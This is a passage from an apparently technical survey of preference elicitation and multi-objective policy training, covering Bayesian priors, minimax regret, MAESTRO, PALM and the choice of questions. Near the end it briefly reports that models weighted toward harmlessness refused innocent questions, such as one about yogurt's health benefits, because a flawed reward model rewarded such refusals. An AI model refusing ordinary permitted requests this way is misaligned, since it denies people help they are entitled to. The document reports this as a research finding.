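The researchers used the answers of 51 pregnant women whose preferences an earlier study had recorded in full to estimate an average and a spread for the utility of each outcome, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). These estimates defined the prior distribution for a new patient's utilities. The database was too small to show reliably how the utilities of different outcomes were related, so the researchers treated them as independent in the experiments.

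The system then repeated four steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the average utilities.
2. Estimate how much the patient would lose, on average, by following it.
3. Stop and recommend the strategy if this expected loss is below a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

Each question offered the patient a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If she preferred the certain outcome to a 70% chance of the best one, the certain outcome's utility had to be above 0.7, and the system discarded the part of the distribution below 0.7. Interviewers normally repeat such questions about one outcome until they find the odds at which the patient is indifferent. Chajewska and colleagues' system could switch to another outcome whenever asking about it was more useful for the decision.

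The system estimated the expected loss by drawing many possible utility functions from the current distribution. For each one, it found the best strategy and measured how far the current recommendation fell short of it. In the updating example, the expected loss of Fast is 0.45 when every w is equally likely. If the firm then says it prefers Fast to Careful, and its answers are always right, the expected loss drops to about 0.002. A system with a threshold of 0.01 would stop there. The maximum regret after the same answer is 0.1, because it counts only the worst remaining weight.

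To test the system, they estimated the prior from four fifths of the women and used the recorded preferences of the rest to answer the questions. They tried two thresholds and repeated the test for each possible age of the mother.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, across ages | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss, across ages | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
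| Largest loss for any woman | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were therefore usually enough for a decision with 108 outcomes. The system generally overestimated the remaining loss, so it rarely stopped too soon. Most questions were also far from the patient's point of indifference, which makes them easier to answer.

But under the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28, many times the average. The stopping rule limits the average loss across the women the system treats as possible, so a particular woman can lose much more. The test also left out the human error that Boutilier's later model allows for. The system treated every answer as true, and the recorded preferences never contradicted each other.

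### How much the prior matters

In the updating example, the agent switches to Balanced if the average w is below 1/3, and to Careful if it is below 2/7. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the average is 0.3 and the agent chooses Balanced. If the range is 0 to 0.5, the average is 0.25 and it chooses Careful.

Small errors near these boundaries do little harm, because the policies there are worth almost the same. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for turning people's knowledge into priors, notes more generally that even a considerable bias in the prior may hardly affect the final decision, so it is worth checking how much the decision depends on the prior.

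The same review warns about priors that give too little probability to extreme values, which people find hard to judge. If a prior wrongly gives a value no probability at all, no amount of evidence can correct the mistake. For example, if the prior rules out every w below 0.4, the average can never fall below 0.4, and the agent will run Fast however often the firm says it prefers Careful.

A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because its results depend on the scales, as the minimax-regret choice does. If each reliability point were a quarter of the size, the expected utilities would be 9.5 for Careful, 8 for Balanced and 7 for Fast.

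Averaging has a deeper problem when people may value things on different scales. Boutilier (2003) later pointed out that the decision can depend on how one represents each possible utility function. Suppose again that the firm cares either only about speed or only about reliability, with equal probability. Its best and worst policies differ by 7 points if it cares about speed and by 3 if it cares about reliability, so the average favours speed. One could just as well score the worst policy as 0 and the best as 1 in each case. The firm's preferences would be the same, but Balanced would now win with 0.52, against 0.5 each for Fast and Careful.

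Choosing between these scales means deciding how much a gain for one possible user counts against a loss for another, which the probabilities don't determine. Boutilier (2002) suggests that readers worried about this measure utility in money or another common unit. That works well for a firm that can price an hour of downtime, but less well for prenatal testing.

### Priors from other users and from language models

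The most natural source of a prior is a record of earlier users. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used such a record to decide how an AI assistant should answer a question, such as how much detail to give or what tone to use. Their system learned which preferences tend to go together, asked each new user five questions, and inferred the user's other preferences from the answers. A user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so the system can ask about those next.

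On a scale where 0 meant ignoring the user's preferences and 100 meant knowing them all, the system's responses scored 77–87 across four kinds of task. Asking nothing and assuming that every user has the population's average preferences scored 72–82. A language model trained by trial and error to ask good questions did worse than this baseline on three of the four. So most of the benefit came from knowing the population's average preferences, and the user's five answers added about 4 to 6 points. These users were simulated, and real ones would be less consistent.

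A new service has no earlier users from whom to estimate a prior, so *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used a language model. Given a description of a traveller, for example, the model estimated how much that person would pay to save an hour. The paper converted such estimates into the mean of a prior, gave the prior a fixed spread, and updated it on the person's actual choices with a logistic model. Asking for prices also gave the weights a common unit.

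In tests on seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, the language model's prior predicted a person's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior did, before seeing any of them. For trips in London, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 78% for a model fitted to the choices of about 1,200 other travellers. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, it was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. On three of the datasets, its advantage in accuracy disappeared after one observed choice.

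Language models are much worse at judging how uncertain they should be. Arcanjo and colleagues also had the model give a plausible range for each estimate, but had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before learning from choices was as fast as with the fixed-spread prior. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for ranges that should contain the true value of a population statistic 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it 9–44% of the time. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in six leading models.

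This overconfidence does no harm if an agent must choose a policy immediately and will learn nothing more, because only the average matters. It becomes a problem when answers arrive, because an agent with too narrow a prior barely updates its estimate. Arcanjo and colleagues' results fit this. Before their method had seen any choices, replacing its fixed spread with one estimated from other users changed its predictions by at most 2 percentage points. But the method then learned faster from new choices on six of the seven datasets.

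Updating with Bayes' rule is also safer than leaving the updating to the language model. When Arcanjo and colleagues had the model predict choices directly from a list of earlier ones, it was up to 18 points less accurate than their method and never significantly better. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested models on a very simple task, choosing repeatedly between three options with fixed rewards. Changing only the options' names could turn near-optimal behaviour into nearly the worst possible.

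Users can also correct the agent's assumptions directly. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that, after each choice the user makes, states in plain language what it would infer from that choice. The user can confirm or edit these statements. The system builds a prior from the corrections and combines it with the choices. A manager could then object to "you care mainly about speed" before the agent acts on it.

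### Averages or guarantees

Bayesians argue that an agent which ignores probabilities wastes information. Suppose an agent knows from records that 95% of similar firms have a w of 0.8 and the other 5% care only about reliability. An agent using minimax regret still chooses Balanced, because both kinds of firm are possible. But Fast is worth 1.28 points more on average, and Balanced is better only for the 5%, by one point.

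Averaging also avoids the trouble with new options, because a policy's score doesn't depend on which other policies are available. If Lockdown becomes available and every w is equally likely, Lockdown scores 5 and the agent still runs Fast, which scores 5.5.

Robust decision theorists reply that without such records, a prior over a stranger's values is largely invented, and that a high average does not guarantee a good outcome for the individual user. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) argue that robotics, finance and healthcare often need more protection than an average gives. They also consider planning for the worst possible reward too pessimistic, so they combine the average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

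The Bayesian agent may not need many records, though. To justify Fast on average, it only needs to know that the mean of w is above 1/3, not the whole distribution. A survey of a few dozen similar firms could often establish that. Without such a survey, the score of 5.5 for Fast depends on an assumption about the firm.

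## Policies trained in advance for every weighting

Under both minimax regret and Bayesian expected utility, an agent commits to one policy before it knows the user's weights. An agent can instead prepare a good policy for every weighting and choose among them once it learns the weights. The updating agent needs no training for this, because it keeps its three policies and runs whichever is best once it learns w. If it receives the firm's true w, its regret is zero.

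Most agents learn each policy by trial and error, and they can't learn a separate one for every weighting because there are infinitely many. Researchers therefore train either a single weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as input, or a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every weighting.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

A weight-conditioned policy is usually a neural network that receives the weights alongside the current situation. Training repeats four steps:

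1. Draw a set of weights w at random.
2. Give w to the network and let it act.
3. Score the outcome on each goal and combine the scores using the same w.
4. Adjust the network so that actions with a high weighted sum become more likely when it receives similar weights.

If π_w is the network's behaviour when it receives w, this training maximises

E[w·v(π_w)]

where the average runs over the distribution that supplies the weights. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this objective with uniformly distributed weights, on tasks that include managing an energy system and driving on a highway.

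A trial under one set of weights also helps with the others, because the agent records the score on each goal separately. If the updating agent installs a release at once while training with w = 0.8, it can later calculate what the same result would have been worth at w = 0.1. Mu and colleagues adopt a learning rule that uses this. Its network estimates the future score on each goal for every action and every weighting. To improve the agent's behaviour for w, the rule searches the estimates for all weightings and uses the one worth most under w.

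With a large enough network and enough training, the distribution of the trade-off weights would hardly matter, provided it covered all of them. This is because the highest possible average performance comes from doing as well as possible for each weighting separately. But real networks have limited capacity and use the same parameters for every weighting, so improving performance for one can worsen it for another.

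### Steering a language model

The simplest way to fit a language model to different weightings is to fine-tune a separate copy for each, but this soon takes too much compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares several methods that use less.

One approach is to write the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A single model then serves everyone, and it learns from the weighted reward what the percentages mean.

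Another option is to average models. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, fine-tunes one copy of a model for each goal and then averages the copies' parameters in proportion to the goals' weights. For weights of 0.75 and 0.25, each parameter of the new model is three quarters of its value in one copy plus one quarter of its value in the other. The copies must share an architecture and a starting point. Bone Soups, a 2025 successor, trains the copies on uneven mixtures of the goals instead of on single goals. It can outperform Rewarded Soups, but Lee and colleagues found that its range of trade-offs collapsed for some mixtures, including the method's recommended one.

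Decoding-time mixing, introduced in 2024, leaves the specialists' parameters unchanged. Each specialist predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the system combines the predictions according to the user's weights. Users can change the weights at any moment, but the system must run every specialist for each token, and the specialists must share a vocabulary.

Averaging and mixing both save training, but the specialists may never have practised the compromise that the user asks for. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which three actions score (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.6) on two goals. A user with equal weights should get the third action, worth 0.6. Specialists for the single goals would learn only the first two, and any random choice between those is worth 0.5. Averaging parameters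 differs from choosing at random and may do better or worse, but it includes no search for the third action.

How much this matters depends on how the goals conflict. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes three typical patterns. If the goals are aligned, one policy is best for every weighting. If the achievable trade-offs lie on a straight line, the two extreme policies and mixtures of them cover them all. If the trade-offs bulge outwards from that line, as in Wang's example, some users need policies in between.

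The updating example is close to the straight-line pattern. Running Fast 70% of the time and Careful 30% gives (7.9, 1.9) on average, which is 0.1 below Balanced on each goal.

### MAESTRO and the choice of training weights

Drawing the training weights from a fixed distribution can leave some trade-offs badly trained. If the updating agent draws w uniformly, only one draw in 21 lands where Balanced is best, so a network could fail to learn Balanced at those weights with almost no effect on its average score. That would be harmless here, because Fast or Careful always scores within 0.1 of Balanced there, but in other problems it can be serious. Suppose 10% of the weightings are hard, and a change to the network raises its score by 1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 1 on the hard ones. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training would favor the change.

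A designer also cannot easily pick a better distribution of weights beforehand. Lee and colleagues tried three on HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations for training assistants. One favoured extreme weights, one was uniform, and one favoured nearly equal weights. The last was the best when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

The MAESTRO method writes the weights into the prompt and lets an adversary change the distribution they are sampled from during training. This is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights with one positive parameter per goal. Every parameter starts at 1, which makes all weightings equally likely. Raising the parameters together concentrates the samples around one weighting, and lowering them pushes the samples towards the extremes.

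In each round, the adversary draws eight sets of weights and shifts its distribution towards those under which the model's responses score low. The model then answers 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution, and trains on the weighted rewards. Because the adversary adjusts a distribution instead of picking the single worst weighting, the training doesn't jump to a new weighting whenever the worst one changes.

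However, a search for low scores can miss high regret. In the updating example, even a perfect weight-conditioned policy scores only about 3.7 at w = 2/7, its lowest score, because no policy can do better there. An adversary looking for low scores would keep returning to that weight, where the three policies are worth nearly the same. It would overlook a network that wrongly ran Balanced at w = 0.9, because Balanced still scores a high 7.4 there, although Fast would have scored 9.1.

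In practice, MAESTRO's adversary uses each response's approximate rank within its batch, so that a goal with numerically larger scores doesn't dominate. This changes which weights the adversary favours, but the adversary still doesn't compare a response with the best possible one. Lee and colleagues call the adversary's update a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, for pairs of goals and tested it at eleven evenly spaced weightings. Besides the two averaging methods, they compared MAESTRO with Rewards-in-Context, which writes a target score for each goal into the prompt, and Panacea, which builds the weights into the network's layers and draws them from a fixed distribution. The table gives each method's weighted score at the weighting where it did worst, averaged over five runs. The assistant tasks use BeaverTails,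 a set of prompts that includes many harmful requests. The training times are for the BeaverTails harmless–helpful task.

| Method | Training time (GPU hours) | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
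| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

MAESTRO clearly performed best on both assistant tasks and took less than half the training time of any rival. Its trade-offs were at least as good as those of eleven separate models, which together took 102 GPU hours to train. A model trained for a single weighting should in principle do at least as well at that weighting, so the separate models probably fell short of their best possible performance.

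On summaries, three of the four rival methods had a better worst case than MAESTRO. The two goals hardly conflict there, so an adversary has little to exploit. When Lee and colleagues used a different measure of summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting.

The best evidence that the adversary itself helps comes from a comparison that replaced it with each of the three fixed distributions and left the rest of MAESTRO unchanged. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives, with a modest gain on harmlessness and helpfulness and a much larger one on humour and helpfulness. However, the table omits MO-ODPO, a similar method that also writes weights into the prompt. Lee and colleagues could not get it to produce a range of behaviour on their small model, though its developers did so with a larger model and longer training.

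MAESTRO's model also learned something about following percentages in general. After training on one pair of goals, it responded to weights for the other pair when only the prefix changed. Its responses covered four to five times the range of the original model's responses to the same prompts.

### How much data every weighting needs

An agent that can store what it has learned about its environment may not need a weight-conditioned network. Wang studies how much data such an agent must collect. The agent knows how every state and action scores on each goal, from 0 to 1, but not the transition probabilities. It can query a simulator, which returns one random next state for any state and action.

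The agent makes all its queries before anyone specifies the weights w. Afterwards, it must be able to produce, for any w, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible from every starting state. The guarantee must hold for all weightings at once, so a user may choose w after inspecting what the agent has learned.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and m the number of goals. H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and measures roughly how many future steps matter. Wang proves that the number of queries needed is about

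(S·A·H³/ε²) · min{S, log(e·m)}

where log is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.72. The formula leaves out factors that grow only logarithmically with S, A, H and 1/ε. The part in brackets is the known cost of learning a good policy for one fixed reward, so the minimum is the extra factor for serving every weighting. It is about 1.7 for two goals, 3.3 for ten and 5.6 for a hundred, if there are at least that many states. Earlier guarantees for this setting grew in proportion to the number of goals. Wang also proves a nearly matching lower bound, which applies even to agents that choose each query in light of the earlier answers.

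The upper bound comes from a simple method in which the agent queries every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans for the weighted reward once it receives w.

The amount of data needed grows so slowly because any weighted mixture of the m rewards is close to a plain average of some k of them, with repeats allowed. There are at most mᵏ such averages, and the data needed to handle every reward on a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, here at most k·log m. High precision requires a large k, but Wang's proof works from coarse averages to fine ones, which keeps the large k from inflating the total amount of data.

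The factor never exceeds S because S times the data needed for a single reward is enough for every possible reward between 0 and 1.

An agent like the updating one, whose environment has a manageable number of states, needs little more data to prepare for all weightings than for one. However, the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how much data to collect, because the proof's constants run to about a million. It also doesn't account for computing time, and it doesn't apply to language models, which have far too many possible states to query one by one.

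### PALM: a few policies that cover every weighting

Planning again for each new w is cheap in a small decision process, but not when every plan is a fine-tuning run. Kim, Moondra and colleagues' method, PALM, therefore trains a few models and guarantees that one of them is nearly right for any weighting. Kim and colleagues call a set of policies P an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, some policy π in P satisfies

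J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·opt(w) − δ

Here J_w(π) is the weighted value w·v(π), minus an optional penalty for moving too far from the original model, and opt(w) is the highest J_w that any policy achieves. The portfolio may fall short of opt(w) by a fraction ε of opt(w) plus a fixed amount δ.

Fast and Careful form such a portfolio for the updating agent. They fall furthest short of the best policy at w = 0.3, where each is worth 3.7 and Balanced is worth 3.8. With ε = 0, δ can be as low as 0.1, so the agent could delete Balanced and still offer every firm a policy within 0.1 of its best.

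PALM starts by building a grid of weightings. Small weights need finer steps than large ones. With even steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point to (0.95, 0.05) might be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. But steps that shrink in proportion to the weight would never reach zero. PALM therefore sets the largest weight to 1 and chooses each of the others from the list 0, α, α(1+μ), α(1+μ)², and so on up to 1. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. With two goals, α = 1/8 and μ = 1, this gives nine values of w: 0, 1/9, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and 1.

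PALM's lazy search avoids training policies for most of the grid points. The best achievable value is a convex function of the weights, so between two weightings it never lies above the straight line joining their best values. PALM trains a new policy only where this line is too far above the value that existing policies achieve.

Suppose the updating agent has to train its policies one at a time, and accepts a shortfall of 0.2. It starts at the two ends and finds Careful, worth 4 at w = 0, and Fast, worth 10 at w = 1. The ceiling between them is 4 + 6w. On the grid, the gap between the ceiling and the better of the two policies is largest at w = 1/3, where the ceiling is 6 and Fast is worth 4. The agent trains a policy there and finds that 4 is the best possible value. This lowers the ceiling to 4 between 0 and 1/3, and to Fast's value above 1/3. The largest remaining gap on the grid is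 0.2, at w = 1/5, so the agent stops after three training runs instead of nine.

The last stage, pruning, removes redundant policies. PALM first keeps the policy that is good enough at the most grid points, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining points until the whole grid is covered. In the example, Fast covers the six points from 1/3 upwards and Careful covers the other three. PALM therefore removes the third policy, whether the training run at w = 1/3 produced Balanced or another copy of Fast.

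Kim and colleagues prove that, for d goals, the portfolio contains at most

d·(2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. The factor d counts the choices of which weight to set to 1. The bracket bounds how many values each of the other d − 1 weights can take, which is why d − 1 is the exponent. PALM divides μ equally between the grid, the search and the pruning, and this makes the grid's steps finer and turns what would otherwise be a 2 into a 6.

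The corresponding errors are at most ε = 2μ and δ = 3dαR + 2μF, where R is the largest total reward any policy can earn (ignoring signs) and F is the largest possible penalty. Smaller values of μ and α give a better guarantee, but the portfolio may be larger. If fine-tuning doesn't find the best policy for a weighting, that error adds to the total.

These numbers are far too pessimistic for planning. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the portfolio may fall 20% short plus δ, and the bound allows 556 policies for two goals and about 86 million for four. In the experiments, PALM needed very few:

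| Task | Goals | Weightings in grid | Policies computed | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful answers to maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Good and safe responses | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful, harmless and humorous assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer (general helpfulness) | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models for the first and last tasks and used decoding-time mixing for the other two. They compared PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, and measured the worst shortfall over a set of test weightings. PALM's worst shortfall was usually smaller, most consistently for larger portfolios.

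The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because PALM computed 11 or 12 policies on HelpSteer and kept five, while the other methods computed only the policies they kept. A fairer test applied the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, using a similar amount of computation. The even grid still generally did worse than PALM, so the uneven grid seems to help.

One example shows why spacing the weights evenly wastes models. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as one with (0, 1). PALM selected weights of about (0.7, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.5), and the model with those weights gave a distinctly different answer.

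In the HelpSteer task, a separate scoring model rated each response on 19 qualities, and Kim and colleagues built the portfolio from four of these that overlapped little. When they tested the portfolio on weightings over all 19 qualities, the shortfall grew only moderately. They also prove that if each user cares about only a few goals, the bound on portfolio size grows much more slowly with the total number of goals.

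Tasks with many distinct compromises need a larger portfolio of policies. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely mixtures of a few policies could reproduce the behaviour of the best policy for each weighting. In a small test problem, the average mismatch fell from 0.186 with three policies to almost nothing with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.44 with three policies to 0.23 with 15. A mismatch in behaviour does not necessarily mean an equally large loss of value.

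### Supplying the weights

Training a policy for every weighting still leaves open which weighting the user wants. Suppose the firm cares only about reliability, so its true w is 0, but someone sets the input to 0.5 as a neutral default. Even with perfect training, the policy runs Fast and the firm loses 3, whereas Balanced would have lost 2.

The most direct way to get weights is to have the user set a slider. But people find weights hard to state, as earlier sections explained, and the effects of moving the slider can be very uneven. In the updating example, moving it from 0.28 to 0.34 takes the firm from Careful through Balanced to Fast, while moving it from 0.34 to 1 changes nothing. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result that evenly spaced weights generally produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs.

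A menu of presets lets users choose a policy without giving numerical weights. Kim and colleagues suggest showing users the policies in a portfolio, with their scores and some example responses, and letting them pick. Users can inspect how each preset behaves, and a provider can test a handful of models far more thoroughly than a continuous range. For the updating agent, the menu would be Fast and Careful. A firm that picks the better one for its own weights never loses more than 0.1.

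Software can also estimate the weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict them from the user's prompt. The network learns from responses that people preferred, with each goal's weight based on the response's score on that goal. This treats a high score as evidence of a high weight, which can be badly wrong. If a firm prefers Fast, with scores of 10 and 1, the formula in its basic form puts more than 99.9% of the weight on speed, although the firm's choice shows only that w is above 1/3. Two users who type the same prompt also get the same weights, even if their priorities differ.

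*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the weight-predicting network and training the language model. The predictor learns partly from reward scores and partly from which weights make good responses easy for the model to produce. The weights may therefore reflect what is easy for the model to produce as well as what users want. Such estimates are reasonable defaults, but they do not replace information about the particular user.

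Finally, the agent can fall back on a decision rule. The Bayesian rule fits a weight-conditioned policy well, because feeding in the average weights produces the policy with the highest expected utility. Minimax regret fits less well. An input of 0.3 happens to produce Balanced, but when Lockdown was available, the rule selected Careful. Careful was then not the best policy for any w, so no input would make a perfectly trained weight-conditioned policy run it.

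A portfolio can also serve an agent poorly if the agent has to choose a policy without knowing w. If the updating agent has deleted Balanced, its best remaining single policy is Fast, and its maximum regret rises from 2 to 3. Randomising removes most of this increase. If the agent picks Fast with probability 0.7 and Careful with probability 0.3, its maximum expected regret is 2.1, only 0.1 more than with Balanced. More generally, when a policy's value is its weighted sum and a portfolio is within δ of the best for every weighting, some random mixture of the portfolio's policies has a maximum expected regret at most δ above the minimum.

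### What weighted sums miss

Even with the right inputs, this kind of training can't produce every policy that someone might reasonably want. Suppose the updating agent could learn a fourth policy, Steady, worth (6, 2.6). None of the other three policies beats Steady on both goals, but some mixtures of Balanced and Careful do, so Steady isn't the best policy for any w. A perfectly trained weight-conditioned policy would therefore never run it.

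Suppose the firm's contracts require a reliability of at least 2.5, and the firm wants as much speed as possible within that limit. Of the four policies, only Steady and Careful qualify, and Steady is twice as fast as Careful, but no setting of the slider selects Steady. Running Balanced 75% of the time and Careful 25% of the time would give an average speed of 6.75 and an average reliability of 2.5, which meets the requirement on average and is faster than Steady. But if the requirement applies to each period separately, this mix fails because Balanced falls below 2.5 whenever it runs.

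Some methods let users ask for a level of each goal instead of a weight, which suits such requirements better. Rewards-in-Context does this with target scores, but it depended heavily on the models that supplied the scores. When Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models not used in training, its results fell far behind, while MAESTRO stayed ahead.

The second set of reward models also showed that neither weights nor target levels can correct a flawed reward model. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness score rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. A user who asks for more harmlessness gets more of the behaviour the score rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake.

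## Choosing which question to ask

Because the firm will answer only a few questions, the agent should ask those whose answers are likely to change what it does. Some methods look for the question that most reduces worst-case regret, and others for the one that most raises the expected value of the final choice.

### Types of question

A bound query asks whether an unknown number is at least some threshold. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries to ask about the reward for taking a given action in a given state. The user only has to say yes or no, but must still think about value in numbers. A designer can avoid this by turning the query into a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery, but the user then has to reason about probabilities. Chajewska and colleagues used standard gambles for prenatal testing.

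An agent can also ask the user to compare two outcomes, two records of behaviour or two whole policies. Regan and Boutilier point out that comparing policies helps people separate immediate reward from long-term value, which they tend to confuse, but takes a lot of thought. Comparing records of behaviour also helps with this confusion, but the records may be full of irrelevant detail. A summary that counts the events that matter, such as releases installed and outages, might be easier to judge.

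| Type | Example for the updating firm | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | Is one more point of speed worth losing a point of reliability? | Judging abstract scores |
| Gamble | Would you rather have Balanced for certain, or a coin toss between Fast and Careful? | Reasoning about chance |
| Comparison of records | Which month went better, the one with ten releases and two outages or the one with three releases and none? | Ignoring irrelevant detail |
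| Comparison of policies | Should the agent run Fast or Careful? | Foreseeing long-term effects |
| Permission | May the agent restart the database during working hours? | Small for one question, large for a long list |

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) chose to ask people to compare options for their work on how Los Angeles allocates scarce housing to homeless people. They report that policy-makers can choose between two allocation policies but find it very hard to state all their preferences. Asking which option people prefer also produces fewer errors than asking how strongly they prefer it. Surveys of this kind usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people.

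With only two goals, the answer to any comparison puts a bound on w. For example, the firm prefers Fast to Balanced only if w is above 1/3. The agent can also start with a threshold and find a comparison that tests it. The first question in the table tests whether w is at least 1/2.

### One question for the firm

Suppose that every w is equally likely, that the firm always answers correctly, and that the agent may ask one question. If the agent asks "Fast or Balanced?", the firm picks Fast with probability 2/3. In that case w is above 1/3 and averages 2/3, so Fast is worth 7. If the firm picks Balanced, w is below 1/3 and averages 1/6. The agent should then run Careful, worth 3.83, even though it wasn't one of the options in the question. The average over both answers is 5.944, compared with 5.5 without asking, so the question is worth 0.444. Learning w exactly would be worth only slightly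 more, 0.452.

The question also reduces the worst-case regret. Before the firm answers, the lowest maximum regret the agent can guarantee with a single policy is 2. If the firm picks Fast, the maximum regret falls to zero. If it picks Balanced, the agent can run Careful, which has a regret of at most 1/3 under any of the remaining weights.

Asking whether w is at least 1/2 looks more efficient, because the answer halves the range. Information theory measures what a reliable answer reveals in bits. If the two possible answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the question yields

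−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is greatest, at 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. "Fast or Balanced?" yields only 0.918 bits. But a "no" to the halving question leaves weights from 0 to 1/2, where every policy still has a maximum regret of at least 2, and the question is worth only 0.25 on average.

| Question | Tests whether w is above | Information (bits) | Maximum regret after the less helpful answer | Expected gain in value |
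|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced or Careful? | 2/7 | 0.863 | 0.14 | 0.449 |
| Fast or Careful? | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.10 | 0.450 |
| Fast or Balanced? | 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.33 | 0.444 |
| Is w at least 1/2? | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Is w at least 0.8? | 0.8 | 0.722 | 2 | 0 |

"Fast or Careful?" is the best question by either measure of decision quality. For any threshold t up to 4/7, the agent should run Fast after a "yes" and Careful after a "no", and the question is worth 3t − 5t². This value is greatest at t = 0.3, where Fast and Careful tie. The last question in the table is worthless because the agent would run Fast after either answer.

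A fact can also matter to the user without changing the best decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. One task is to blend ingredients for candy. If the agent knows everything except that the price of glucose syrup has changed, it expects a profit of $3,250, when the most it can actually make is $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking about the syrup would not improve the decision. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best blend.

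Language models are not yet good at telling facts that change the best plan from similar-sounding facts that don't. The four frontier models that Tang and colleagues tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of those that didn't.

### Questions that lower the worst case

Regan and Boutilier compared two simple rules for choosing bound queries. Both set the threshold at the midpoint of a reward's current range, so any answer halves that range. The halve-largest-gap rule asks about the reward with the widest range. The current-solution rule multiplies the width of each range by how often the agent would collect that reward under the current minimax-regret policy or the adversary's rival policy, whichever is higher, and asks about the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever collects a reward, narrowing its range can't reduce the current regret.

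They tested the rules on 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered every question correctly. With the current-solution rule, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At that point, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured as the total width of the ranges. Halve-largest-gap left 15.6% of the uncertainty, but regret fell more slowly. Many of its questions concerned rewards that hardly affected the choice of policy, while the current-solution rule produced no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones.

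The current-solution rule usually found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions, and needed the rest to prove the policy was good. In the larger server problem, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations of state and action. Servers compute the answers in this problem by running simulations, but 200 questions would be too many for a human manager.

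The current-solution rule determines which quantity to ask about, but not the threshold. The updating agent has only one unknown, so under both rules it would first ask whether w is at least 1/2. If the firm said no, the agent would ask about 1/4, and if the firm then said yes, about 3/8. After those three questions, the maximum regret could still be 0.25, whereas "Fast or Careful?" reduces it to 0.1 at once.

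In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier use standard gamble questions, each about the utility of one outcome, and also choose the threshold. As the threshold rises, a "yes" becomes more informative and a "no" less so. Plotted against the threshold, the regret remaining after each answer is a series of straight-line segments, so a computer can find the best threshold exactly.

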